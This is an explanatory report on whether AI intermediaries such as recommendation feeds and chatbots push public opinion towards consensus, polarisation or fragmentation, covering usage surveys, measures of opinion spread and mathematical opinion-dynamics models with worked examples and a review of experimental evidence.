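# AI intermediaries and the convergence or fragmentation of human opinion

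## The question and how agreement is measured

People form opinions with help from neighbours, teachers, newspapers and broadcasters. A growing part of that help now comes from or through artificial intelligence. An AI intermediary is an AI system that stands between people and information, or between one person and another. Examples include the recommendation systems that fill social media feeds and assistants such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of it. If a billion people consult such systems, their opinions might draw together, split into two opposed camps, or scatter into many groups that have little to do with one another.

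When opinion divides into two camps that share few premises, they find it hard to bargain, accept losing an election, or act together on a problem that both recognise. The harm from uniformity is less visible. People who get their information from many places make different mistakes and can catch one another's, whereas people who all get it from one place tend to make the same mistake, and few of them are in a position to notice. The technology news site The Decoder, in *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, says that chatbots may reinforce what each user already believes and fragment public debate, or may widen the range of perspectives people meet. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, leans towards the view that chatbots draw people away from the fringe. That would ease the worry about division but might add to the worry about uniformity.

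### The kinds of AI intermediary

A feed ranks posts that other people wrote and shows some of them to a user, who need not have asked for anything. An assistant answers a question, so it determines both which facts the user sees and how they are worded. The AI summaries that search engines place above their results do the same for people who never open a chatbot. Writing aids redraft a message before it is sent, and explainers summarise what an opponent said, so each side reads an altered version of the other's words.

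Any of these can also have memory. A system that stores what it has learned about a user can adapt its later output to that user (personalisation), so two people who ask the same question may get different answers. One product can also have several roles. A voter might ask an assistant what a ballot measure would do, have it draft a letter to the council, and a week later get an answer that takes her opposition to the measure into account.

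These differences could push a population's opinions in different directions. An assistant that gives everyone the same answer exposes them all to a common influence, while a feed fitted to each user exposes neighbours to different ones. The setting also differs. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people on social media speak to an audience and have a reputation to keep up, whereas someone using a chatbot usually has a practical problem and no audience. Other people don't see the chatbot's reply, so they can't dispute it.

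### How many people use them, and for what

OpenAI now reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT, and Google more than a billion monthly users of its assistant Gemini, according to Kotran. Survey data from the United States provide better evidence than these company totals. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots, with about a quarter using them every day. The share using ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in a year. More people, about 60%, read AI summaries in search results. Republicans and Democrats use chatbots at almost the same rate (49% and 50%), but use differs greatly by age, from 66% of adults under 30 to 23% of those aged 65 and over.

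News makes up a modest part of chatbot use. About four in ten American adults search for information with chatbots, but only 13% said they get news from them (Gottfried and colleagues). The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose internationally from 7% to 10% in a year, and that just 1% of people call them their main source. In the same institute's annual survey, 54% of people across 48 countries and territories got news from social media and video networks, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Feeds are therefore still a much larger AI intermediary for news than chatbots.

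People use chatbots for news differently from how they use a feed. The most common use, mentioned by 42% of people who get news from chatbots, is asking follow-up questions. About a third ask for summaries of the news, and about a third ask whether a source is reliable, so they rely on the chatbot partly to decide whom to believe. The Reuters Institute also found that only 4% of all respondents always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story. Since just 9% of that sample use chatbots for news, the rate among those users is a little under half.

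Politics is a small share of conversations too. Zu used language models to classify 4.3 million public conversations with AI systems from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them. The definition was broad and included questions about welfare benefits and help with official letters as well as elections. The share was 3.3% in a large collection from public ChatGPT services, but 18.7% among conversations that users had chosen to share by link. None of the collections is a random sample of users, so these figures don't establish the share for the whole public. For comparison, Zu cites Meta's estimate that politics made up about 6% of what Americans saw in their Facebook feeds in 2020, and less than 3% in a later analysis. People have worried about Facebook's influence despite these low shares.

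Most of this political use is practical. In Zu's data, 64.7% of the political messages ask for information or an explanation, 13.0% ask for help with writing, and 11.8% have the system process a document. Only 9.4% argue or give an opinion. If assistants change political opinions, they probably do it more by how they explain things than by winning debates.

The question matters more during elections. In October 2026, while voting in the US midterms was under way, some voters were asking chatbots to research their ballot and even help them choose candidates, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026).

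### What can happen to a population's opinions

Mathematical models usually treat an opinion as a number, here between 0 (fully against) and 1 (fully in favour), with 0.5 as neutral. Consensus means that everyone ends at or very near the same number, which can be anywhere on the scale, including either extreme. Polarisation means that people gather in two opposed camps that are far apart. Fragmentation means that the population splits into several groups that no longer influence one another.

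Two other terms describe changes in opinion rather than end states. Homogenisation means that the spread of opinions shrinks, whether or not people reach consensus. A collective shift means that the average opinion moves, whether or not the spread changes.

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation. To compute it, take each person's distance from the average, square it, average the squares and take the square root:

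SD = √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / N )

where xᵢ is the opinion of person i, x̄ the average opinion and N the number of people. It is 0 under strict consensus. On a scale from 0 to 1 it can reach 0.5, when half the population sits at each end. An even spread over the whole scale gives about 0.29, and Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the mathematical study of opinion change, suggest that value as a sensible border between distributions nearer to consensus and distributions nearer to polarisation.

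Measuring fragmentation requires counting clusters of opinion, and the count depends on how large a gap must be to separate two clusters. A simple count also gives a cluster of a few people the same weight as one containing half the population. One remedy is to adapt the "effective number" of parties used in political science. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of people holding each opinion, the effective number of opinions is 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …). It equals 2 when two opinions have equal support and falls towards 1 as support shifts to one of them.

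Extremity needs a separate measure. Starnini and colleagues describe two: the average distance of opinions from neutral, and the fraction of people who hold extreme opinions.

### The same spread, different societies

Consider three invented populations of 100 people each.

| Population | Where people stand | Average | Standard deviation | Effective number of opinions | Average distance from neutral | People at 0 or 1 |
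|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 50 at 0.3; 50 at 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Broad middle | 5 at 0.1; 30 at 0.3; 30 at 0.5; 30 at 0.7; 5 at 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Centre with fringes | 8 at 0; 84 at 0.5; 8 at 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.08 | 16 |

The three distributions have the same average and standard deviation, but the two camps have nobody in the middle, while 84 people in the centre with fringes hold exactly the same opinion. All three fall below the border of 0.29, so by that test even the two camps count as nearer to consensus. Measures of extremity also rank them differently, because the two camps have the largest average distance from neutral, but only the centre with fringes has anyone at the ends of the scale. The number of clusters depends on the gap required to separate them, and the broad middle has five clusters with a gap of 0.2 but only one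 with a gap of 0.3.

Consensus is no easier to rank, because "most consensual" has no single definition. Starnini and colleagues show this with two populations. In the first, 85% say no and 15% say yes. In the second, 80% are neutral, 10% say no and 10% say yes. If no is scored as 0, neutral as 0.5 and yes as 1, the standard deviation is 0.36 for the first population and 0.22 for the second, so the second looks more united. But the effective number of opinions is 1.3 for the first and 1.5 for the second, so by that measure the first looks more united.

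None of these numbers depends on who holds which opinion. Political scientists often want to know this, so they compare the average opinions of the two parties' supporters. If everyone in the camp at 0.3 supports one party and everyone in the camp at 0.7 supports the other, the gap between the averages is 0.4. If each party draws half of its supporters from each camp, the gap is zero, although the opinions are the same. This gap can therefore grow when people switch parties, even if nobody changes their mind.

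Affective polarisation is dislike of the other political side, as distinct from disagreement on issues. Surveys commonly measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party, or its supporters, from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 30 has a gap of 50, and researchers average these gaps across the sample. Some researchers use only the rating of the other side. Either measure can worsen while opinions on taxes or immigration stay the same.

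### When the average moves and the spread does not

Suppose that everyone in the two camps moves 0.3 towards favour, so the camps now stand at 0.6 and 1.0. The average has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, a very large shift, and nobody is left on the opposing side of neutral. But the standard deviation is still 0.2, and the two camps disagree by as much as before. The average distance from neutral has risen from 0.2 to 0.3.

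If both camps instead move towards each other, to 0.4 and 0.6, the average stays at 0.5 and the standard deviation halves to 0.1. This is homogenisation without a collective shift, and without consensus, since two distinct camps remain. A population can also homogenise and shift at the same time. For example, camps at 0.7 and 0.9 have a higher average and a smaller spread than the original pair.

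Many experiments randomly assign people to use an AI system or not, then report only the difference in mean opinion between the two groups. If 100 people all start at 0.5, and using the system moves 50 of them to 0.4 and 50 to 0.6, the average effect is zero. An article about the study might then report that the system does nothing, even though it split people who had agreed into two groups with slightly different opinions.

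Results that look contradictory often come from measuring different things, and they can all be correct. If an assistant moved everyone 0.1 towards some policy, an experiment on persuasion would find an effect, but a study of spread or of the gap between parties would find none, and a survey with feeling thermometers might well find none either.

Researchers also use the word "polarisation" in different ways. Psychologists speak of "group polarisation" when the members of a discussion group all move towards a more extreme position, which can happen even as they come to agree more closely. Some scholars count a split into many groups as polarisation, while others reserve the term for a split into two camps and treat further fragmentation as a decrease in polarisation. Starnini and colleagues doubt that any single measure will suit every purpose, and ask researchers to state which aspect they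 have measured.

Even a term as specific as affective polarisation can refer to different things. Zu compared chatbot conversations just before and just after the Associated Press called the US presidential election for Donald Trump on 6 November 2024, and found that political messages from American users became more opinionated, more emotional and further from the centre, with no comparable change elsewhere. Zu uses affective polarisation to mean the emotional part of this change, rated for each message from 0 (calm) to 3 (hostile). A feeling thermometer records how every respondent feels about both parties, including people who would never write an angry message. Zu's rating covers only messages in which users took a position, and just 8.2% of political conversations in the collection used for this comparison contained one. The increase might mean that Americans came to dislike each other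 more that week, or only that those who already disliked each other were more willing to say so to a chatbot.

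## How opinions spread between people in the models

An AI intermediary affects people who also influence one another, so a model of its effects has to start with how people change each other's opinions. The standard models use an update rule, a formula that calculates everyone's opinion at the next step from everyone's opinion at the current one. Each step represents a round of conversation and has no fixed duration.

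This section applies each rule to the same five made-up people, A to E. Their opinions are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, with an average of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.33. A patient reader can check every result by hand.

### Repeated averaging

The simplest rule carries the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. Each person's next opinion is a weighted average of current opinions:

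xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at step t, and aᵢⱼ is the weight person i gives to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1 and stay the same from step to step.

If all five people give everyone equal weight, they arrive at 0.44 in one step. Suppose instead that they stand in a line, and each gives equal weight to themselves and their immediate neighbours. After one step they hold 0.1, 0.2, 0.433, 0.667 and 0.8. A and E never speak to each other, but in the long run all five still agree, at 0.438. (The result is not exactly 0.44 because A and E, with only one neighbour each, have less influence than the others.)

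The five people approach agreement for two reasons. First, an average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so the highest opinion in the group can never rise and the lowest can never fall. Second, after two steps, C's starting opinion makes up at least a sixth of everyone's opinion, including A's and E's. Because everyone's opinion now shares this part, the gap between the highest and lowest opinions must shrink by at least a sixth every two steps, so it approaches zero.

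Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, give the general condition for consensus. A group reaches it from every possible starting point if and only if, after enough steps, any two people both give some weight, directly or through others, to the same person. A connected network, in which influence can pass from anyone to anyone, meets this condition as long as people give some weight to their own opinion. Otherwise, two people could keep swapping opinions for ever, each fully adopting the other's at every step.

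Consensus can fail if the weight people give to each other's opinions shrinks fast enough. In an example from Hegselmann and Krause, one person never changes their opinion and the other gives it less and less weight. If the weight at step t is 1/t, the second person still ends up agreeing completely with the first, but if it is 1/t², starting from step 2, the second person closes only half the gap between them.

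In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson noticed that a very broad class of models ended in universal agreement. He wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get the divided opinion that studies of real communities had found. The later rules produce that division from several different assumptions.

### Stubbornness

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen let people hold on to where they started. In their rule, each person keeps a weight s on their original opinion at every step:

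xᵢ(t+1) = s xᵢ(0) + (1 − s) Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

With s = 0 this is DeGroot's rule, and with s = 1 nobody changes their opinion. If the five people give everyone equal weight and s is 0.5, their opinions settle at 0.22, 0.32, 0.42, 0.57 and 0.67. Each person ends up half as far from the average as they started, so the standard deviation falls from 0.33 to 0.16. With s = 0.2 it falls to 0.07. In both cases opinions become more alike, but some disagreement remains however long the conversation goes on.

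The value of s can also differ between people. Hegselmann and Krause reproduce a four-person case from Friedkin and Johnsen, with opinions that start at 25, 25, 75 and 85. The third person is completely stubborn, and the other three have an s between 0.2 and 0.3. The four opinions settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75. The average rises from 52.5 to 67.5, but two camps remain. Under DeGroot's rule with the same weights, everyone would end at 75, the third person's opinion.

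### Listening only to people who are close

Both of these rules assume that people give the same weight to an opinion however far it is from their own. Bounded confidence drops that assumption: people are influenced only by opinions close enough to theirs. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, each person moves to the plain average of all opinions within the confidence threshold ε, their own included:

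xᵢ(t+1) = average of all xⱼ(t) for which |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε

With ε = 0.22, A hears B in the first step and moves to 0.1. B hears A and C, who are equally far from B on opposite sides, and stays at 0.2. C hears B but not D, who is 0.3 away, and moves to 0.3. D and E hear each other and both move to 0.8. A and C are now only 0.2 apart, so they hear each other in the second step, and A, B and C all move to 0.2. After that nothing changes, because the three people at 0.2 and the two at 0.8 are too far apart to hear each other.

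The standard deviation has fallen from 0.33 to 0.29, so by that measure the group has become slightly more homogeneous, even though it has split in two. The average distance from neutral is 0.3 both before and after. A and E have become more moderate, but C has become less moderate, moving from 0.4 to 0.2.

With ε = 0.35, C and D hear each other from the start, and the group takes five steps to agree.

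| Step | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.433 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.350 | 0.633 | 0.733 |
| 3 | 0.280 | 0.280 | 0.368 | 0.572 | 0.683 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.437 | 0.437 | 0.541 |
| 5 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 |

The first step is the same as in the line of neighbours under DeGroot's rule, because the same people hear one another. After that, who hears whom changes. A comes within reach of C in the second step, and by the fourth C and D hear everybody. C connects A and B to D, but only weakly. In the second step A and B pull C down to 0.350, which is 0.283 away from D. In a different group, a slightly larger pull could have moved C out of D's reach.

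That is why a chain of small gaps at the start does not guarantee agreement. Hegselmann and Krause show that such a chain always leads to agreement among up to four people, but can fail to do so among five. They also show that people never overtake one another on the scale, and that two neighbours who drift more than ε apart never regain contact. Opinions always stop changing after a finite number of steps.

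### One pair at a time

Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and colleagues developed a similar model in a project on farm and environmental policy in the European Union. Here people meet in random pairs. If their opinions differ by no more than ε, both move towards each other:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + μ (xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t))

and the same for j, where μ, between 0 and 0.5, is the share of the gap that each person covers. If they differ by more than ε, nothing happens. Since the two always move by equal amounts, the average of the whole population stays constant, which is not generally so in the Hegselmann–Krause model.

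The outcome now depends partly on who happens to meet first. With ε = 0.22 and μ = 0.5, if A and B meet first, they both move to 0.1, and C, at 0.4, is too far from either to influence them. If B and C meet first, they move to 0.3 and A stays alone at 0. Either way, three groups form where the Hegselmann–Krause rule gave two. But if people take small steps (μ = 0.1) and B meets A and C in turn, B stays near 0.2 while the other two move toward it, and all three end at 0.2.

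*Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007), a survey of both models, reports that early work found μ affected only how long the process takes. Later studies reviewed by Starnini and colleagues found that small steps can also change the outcome because, as B illustrates, people in the middle stay there longer and connect the outliers to the centre. Lorenz also reports that anyone who could decide who meets whom, and when, could enforce or prevent consensus over a wide range of ε.

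### How many groups form

Most simulations start with opinions spread evenly over the whole scale. Hegselmann and Krause ran their model with 625 random opinions, which reached consensus when ε was large, split into two camps when it was moderate, and formed many small groups when it was very small. In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, the number of major groups is roughly 1/(2ε), rounded down.

| ε | Hegselmann–Krause, single runs with 625 people | Deffuant–Weisbuch, rough rule |
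|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 38 | 50 |

The rule makes sense if each group draws in people from up to ε on either side, so that neighbouring groups end up about 2ε apart. Simulations of the Hegselmann–Krause model had also long shown roughly this spacing. *The 2R-Conjecture for the Hegselmann–Krause Model* (2025) proves that the expected gap approaches 2ε as people become more densely packed along the scale. No one has yet proved the stronger claim that the groups settle into a regular pattern with exactly that spacing.

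The threshold for consensus depends heavily on whom people can talk to. When everyone can hear everyone, the Hegselmann–Krause model reaches consensus from an ε of about 0.2. If each person's number of contacts stays fixed as the population grows, which seems more realistic for a whole country, the threshold is 0.5 (Starnini and colleagues). The Deffuant–Weisbuch model also has a threshold of 0.5 for complete consensus. Between about 0.27 and 0.5, it produces one large central group with a few outliers, so studies that ignore the outliers report a lower threshold.

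Raising ε, which makes people more open-minded, generally leads to more agreement, but there are exceptions. Lorenz describes a range of ε values, below those that produce two camps, at which the Hegselmann–Krause model reaches consensus after a very long time. Hegselmann (2023), in *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, says that the 2002 analysis wrongly suggested smooth transitions, and gives cases in which a consensus breaks down when ε rises.

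Finding all such cases requires exact fractions, because a tiny rounding error can determine whether one person hears another. For example, at ε = 0.3 the five people reach consensus at 0.438, but along the way C and E are at 13/30 and 22/30, exactly 0.3 apart. If a computer rounds this difference up to slightly more than 0.3, C and E don't hear each other, and the group ends at 0.433 instead.

In *Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, Molignini (2025) proved that for any given starting opinions, only a finite number of ε values make a difference to the process. Molignini also proved that stretching all opinions and ε by the same factor leaves the pattern unchanged. The effect of ε therefore depends on its size relative to the range of opinions in the population. An ε of 0.1 has the same effect among people spread between 0.4 and 0.6 as an ε of 0.5 among people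 spread over the whole scale.

The figures for evenly spread opinions may not apply to populations whose opinions start out lopsided or already divided. Lorenz calls the effect of the starting distribution the most important open problem. In the studies Lorenz surveys, discussing several independent issues at once made consensus harder, while discussing issues tied together by a shared budget made it easier, up to a point.

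### Why the groups stop short of the extremes

Bounded confidence produces separate groups, but on its own it never makes anyone more extreme than the most extreme person at the start, because people only move to an average of existing opinions. Those at the ends of the scale hear others on one side only, so they can only move inwards.

Hegselmann and Krause trace how the split develops among 50 people whose opinions start evenly spaced, with ε = 0.2. The people at the extremes move inward first, and opinions bunch up near both ends. These bunches outweigh the thinner middle and pull people above 0.5 up and people below 0.5 down. After a few steps, a gap wider than ε opens in the centre. The moderates end up further from the centre, but the two camps are closer together than the original extremes were.

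If everyone listens to opinions further away on their right than on their left, the group's average opinion shifts to the right, sometimes a long way, but still not past the rightmost starting opinion.

A model needs a mechanism other than averaging, such as repulsion, to push people's opinions outwards. In 2005, Wander Jager and Frédéric Amblard added a second, larger threshold to the Deffuant–Weisbuch model. Two people who differ by more than this threshold move apart when they meet, while two people whose difference falls between the thresholds have no effect on each other. The model also needs a rule that keeps opinions within the scale.

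The two camps that formed with ε = 0.22 are at 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose people more than 0.5 apart now repel each other, with μ = 0.1. When someone at 0.2 meets someone at 0.8, they move to 0.14 and 0.86. Each then pulls their own camp a little further out, so the next meeting between the camps starts from a wider gap. In the end, three people hold 0 and two hold 1. Contact between the camps drives them to these extremes, whereas it would have had no effect under bounded confidence alone.

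Starnini and colleagues report that polarisation in this model is strongest when ε is small and the neutral zone between the thresholds is narrow. Cornacchia and colleagues showed in 2020 that if there is no neutral zone, so that any two people either attract or repel each other, the population can only end in consensus or two camps. But in a model where some pairs of people always repel each other, the whole population eventually adopted the constant opinion of an outside source, even when ε was small. Without the repulsion, people too far from the source would have ignored it.

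Opinions can also become extreme without any hostility, if people exchange arguments rather than positions. In a model by Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache, a person's opinion depends on the balance of arguments for and against that they hold. Suppose two people each accept three of four arguments for a policy, and each rejects a different one. Both have an opinion of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. If one persuades the other to accept the argument they had rejected, the second person moves to 1, even though the two started with the same opinion. When people mostly talk to those who think alike, this process can turn a population near consensus into two opposed camps. It resembles the group polarisation that psychologists have observed in discussion groups.

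### Noise and people who never move

People also change their minds for reasons that have nothing to do with their neighbours. Modellers represent this as noise, for example by adding a small random number to each opinion at every step or by occasionally letting people jump to a random opinion. *Noisy Hegselmann-Krause Systems* (2015) finds that a model with continual noise shows either disorder or a single cluster. Separate groups are permanent without noise, but with it they last only until random drift brings their opinions close enough to influence each other. This casts some doubt on bounded confidence as an explanation for lasting division, at least on a single issue. The paper conjectures that several clusters could coexist if opinions cover more than one issue.

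A few people with fixed opinions can have a disproportionate influence, but how much depends on the rule. If the five stand in a line and follow DeGroot's rule while E stays at 0.9, the other four eventually move to 0.9. If A is fixed too, the other three settle at 0.225, 0.45 and 0.675, evenly spaced between A and E, and never agree.

Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule with ε = 0.22, a fixed E draws D towards 0.9 instead of 0.8 and has no effect on A, B and C. Raising ε to 0.35 leaves E with no followers, because C now connects D to A and B, and the three pull D down until E is beyond D's threshold. A, B, C and D settle at 0.438, while E stays at 0.9. A fixed opinion far from the majority attracts followers only while it is within their threshold.

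Lorenz describes larger versions with a few closed-minded people at both ends of the scale and more open-minded people in between. Depending on their threshold, the open-minded people may form a central group, split between the two ends, or all drift to the same extreme. So averaging can lead a moderate majority to an extreme if someone whose opinion doesn't change is already there. In *Bounded confidence model with fixed uncertainties and extremists* (2016), Mathias, Huet and Deffuant found that opinions in a related model may never settle.

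Differences in open-mindedness can also help people agree. In one simulation of the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, 192 people had an ε of 0.2, which produces two large groups when everyone has it, and eight more open-minded people had an ε of 0.4. The two groups formed at first, but over time the eight brought them together.

### When there is a right answer

None of these rules distinguishes a correct opinion from a mistaken one. For some questions, such as the number of known mammal species, there is a fact to get right, and people can consult evidence as well as each other. Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, added this to their model. Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, who later gave the people in it an AI adviser, writes the rule as

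xᵢ(t+1) = αᵢ τ + (1 − αᵢ) × (average of all opinions within ε)

where τ is the true value and αᵢ is the weight that person i gives to evidence about it. People with an αᵢ above 0 are truth seekers.

If everyone is a truth seeker, even a very weak one, the group reaches consensus on the truth under fairly mild conditions, a result Hegselmann and Krause call the Funnel theorem. In the earlier example of camps at 0.2 and 0.8, with the truth at 0.5 and α = 0.1 for everyone, each step closes a tenth of each camp's distance to the truth, so both camps reach it whether or not they listen to each other.

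The result is less certain when only some people look at the evidence. If D and E are the only truth seekers, they still move to the truth at 0.5, but A, B and C remain at 0.2. The distance of 0.3 is more than the ε of 0.22, so D and E have no influence over them. *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics* (2014) proves that truth seekers always converge to the truth in models of this kind, even when others ignore it, but this does not mean that the others will join them.

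One truth seeker is sometimes enough to lead everyone to the truth, a result Hegselmann and Krause call the Leading the pack theorem. Suppose the truth is 0.8, where D and E already are, and C is the only truth seeker. With α = 0.1, C moves from 0.2 to 0.26 in the first step, still close enough for A and B to follow, and gradually leads them to 0.8. With α = 0.5, C moves straight to 0.5, which is nearer the truth but too far from A and B for them to keep listening, so they stay at 0.2.

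## How well the models describe real people

Each rule in the previous section predicts how far people move, on average, at each distance from the opinion they meet. Experimenters can measure this relationship as a curve. Under DeGroot's rule the curve is a straight line, so someone twice as far away moves twice as far. Under bounded confidence it climbs until the distance reaches ε and then drops to zero. With repulsion it falls below zero at large distances, meaning people move away from the opinion. Psychologists studied this curve long before modellers did. According to *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, early persuasion experiments suggested a straight line, but later ones found that opinion change peaks at some distance and then declines.

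### Measuring the curve

*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) tested for repulsion. In the first experiment, 89 sociology students in Groningen rated 31 issues on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers showed each student one other person's opinion on one issue, asked for the student's opinion again, and repeated this with new people and new issues, for 617 exchanges in all. For each extra point of distance, students moved about 0.34 points further towards the other person, with no clear levelling off at large distances. Some moved away, but mostly when they had nearly agreed to begin with. These students had little room to move closer, so even a random change in their answer tended to count as a move away.

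The second experiment, with 100 participants and 850 live interactions, tested whether people shift their opinions away from those of someone they dislike. In about half of the interactions, participants could learn that their partner had betrayed them in a game, sent them a stigmatising message or studied a different subject. After seeing their partner's opinion, participants moved away from it in 8.7% of these interactions, compared with 7.4% in the control condition, a difference well within chance. But the treatment was mild, with participants rating their liking for the partner at 57 out of 100 on average, compared with 60 in the control condition. The result is therefore weak evidence about how people respond to someone they detest.

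Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, looked for repulsion among people more likely to show it. They recruited 199 Dutch Facebook users with an interest in politics, many with strong opinions, and had them read short posts for or against development aid and tax deals with multinationals. The estimated average movement towards the post was 0.209d − 0.259d², where d is the distance from the post as a share of the scale. The table compares this curve with the one from the Groningen students.

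| Distance | Movement towards the other opinion, Takács and colleagues, first experiment | Movement towards the other opinion, Keijzer and colleagues, first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.21 | −0.05 |

The Dutch curve has the same shape as those in the later persuasion experiments, with a hint of repulsion at distances beyond about 80% of the scale. But the evidence for that shape is thin. A nearly flat straight line predicted the answers just as well, and Keijzer and colleagues call the evidence for repulsion weak. The wording of a post seemed to matter more than its distance from the participant's opinion. The model implies that the most right-wing participants would move away from any post that appealed to harm and fairness, even one they largely agreed with. In a second experiment, 272 people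 read arguments by earlier participants, and their opinions changed no more than those of a control group.

Other experiments mostly show people moving closer together. In *An empirical study on micro influence and macro dynamics of opinion formation*, Mäs reports an online experiment in which opinions shifted in a straight line towards the average of other people's. In *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering*, 16 groups discussed three questions over three rounds, and the majority and minority tended to move towards each other, with the minority generally moving further. But Starnini and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment on wealth redistribution in which people converged more with peers they felt close to, as bounded confidence would suggest, and field experiments on Twitter that found some repulsion.

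### People who do not move at all

These curves are averages, so they don't show that the most common response was to keep one's opinion. In 58% of the interactions in the second Groningen experiment, participants did not change their opinion after seeing their partner's. Chacoma and Zanette, whose 2015 experiment Starnini and colleagues describe, sorted responses into keeping one's opinion, compromising and adopting the other person's. Keeping was the most common, and the choice depended on how confident the two people were, while the distance between their opinions made little difference. Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues also measured confidence in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (2013). They showed 59 people other participants' answers to 15 factual questions, along with how sure those participants were, and used the responses to build a model in which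 groups could either converge or split.

If many people ignore what they see, the average response could shrink with distance either because everyone responds a little less to distant opinions or because fewer people respond to them at all. Researchers also can't easily tell which opinion someone responded to. Suppose that B, at 0.2 in the running example, reads only A's post and moves to 0.1. The other four people have an average opinion of 0.5, so a researcher who knows only that average would conclude that they had repelled B, when A had attracted B.

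In *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*, Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a model that allows for both problems. In it, a person attends to one source and either ignores it or responds. If they respond, their opinion moves by an amount that depends on its distance from the source's. The researchers fitted the model to 15 datasets, using several curves for how movement depends on distance, including a straight line, a sharp threshold, a gradual threshold and one that turns into repulsion. Allowing for attention improved predictions on 14 of the 15 datasets, usually by far more than the choice of curve did. In more than half of the datasets, it also changed the conclusion about whether the curve was straight. Earlier findings for and against bounded confidence may therefore depend a good deal on what researchers assumed about attention.

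### Why a small difference in the curve matters

Suppose the two camps start at 0.2 and 0.8 again, and everyone meets someone from the other camp at each step. If people move towards the other person by 1% of the gap, the camps are 0.08 apart after 100 steps and will eventually agree. If they don't move, the gap stays at 0.6. If they move away by 1% of the gap, the camps reach the two ends of the scale by step 26.

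On a 100-point scale, that first 1% is a shift of 0.6 points. In the first Groningen experiment, individual shifts varied around the predicted ones with a standard deviation of about 13 points. With that much noise, it would take roughly 2,000 exchanges at a distance of 60 points to distinguish an average shift of 0.6 points from zero, and the experiment had only 617 exchanges across all distances. So an experiment can describe the curve fairly well and still leave open whether the population ends in consensus, in separate camps or at the extremes.

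This arithmetic assumes that people respond to the hundredth meeting as they did to the first. Takács and colleagues found that when partners went on to exchange persuasive messages, their opinions shifted far less than they had at first. If responses fade fast enough, the camps stop moving before they meet, as in the earlier example where a shrinking weight closed only half the gap. But when Keijzer and colleagues questioned some of their participants again a week later, the effect of the posts had, if anything, grown. Neither experiment followed people for long enough to show whether responses fade over many meetings.

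The effect of the curve also depends on who meets whom. In a simulation by Keijzer and colleagues, each of 50 people meets only those whose opinions are most similar to their own. When this group includes about 80% of the population, a small drop in the distance at which repulsion begins can turn consensus into two camps at opposite extremes. The same drop changes little when the group is small.

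### Much theory, little validation

Critics have long said that the field produces many models and few tests of them. *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* agrees that data collection has developed separately from theory, and attributes this partly to how hard it is to design an experiment that is both realistic and controlled.

One reply is that many models were never meant as forecasts. Starnini and colleagues explain that these models are meant to show that a few assumptions are enough to produce some outcome, which can refute a claim that the outcome requires something else. For example, *Differentiation without Distancing* (Mäs and Flache, 2013) used the argument-exchange model from the previous section to show that two camps can form without any repulsion. It also reported an experiment whose results supported this, though with only four sessions in each of its three conditions. But stubbornness,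 bounded confidence, repulsion and the exchange of arguments can all leave a population divided, so the division alone is not enough to identify which of them caused it.

Other modellers accept the criticism and have started to test their assumptions. They distinguish calibration (estimating a model's parameters from data) from validation (checking its predictions against data). Keijzer and colleagues calibrated their simulation with the Dutch curve and ran it 10,000 times. The population became less polarised when each person could meet a wider circle of people, because repulsion was too rare to outweigh attraction. However, they took the curve from their first experiment, and they detected no influence in the second. Mäs went on to validation, using the straight line from one experiment to predict the outcome of another, in which polarisation did fall when people could influence one another.

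Few experiments have tested these models on people, and those that have cover only hours or days. The evidence suggests that when people change their opinions in response to another view, they usually move towards it. There is little evidence for a sharp threshold of disagreement beyond which influence stops, and even less that people generally move away from opposing views. This leaves the persistence of disagreement largely unexplained, unless the many people who don't change their opinions are enough to account for it.

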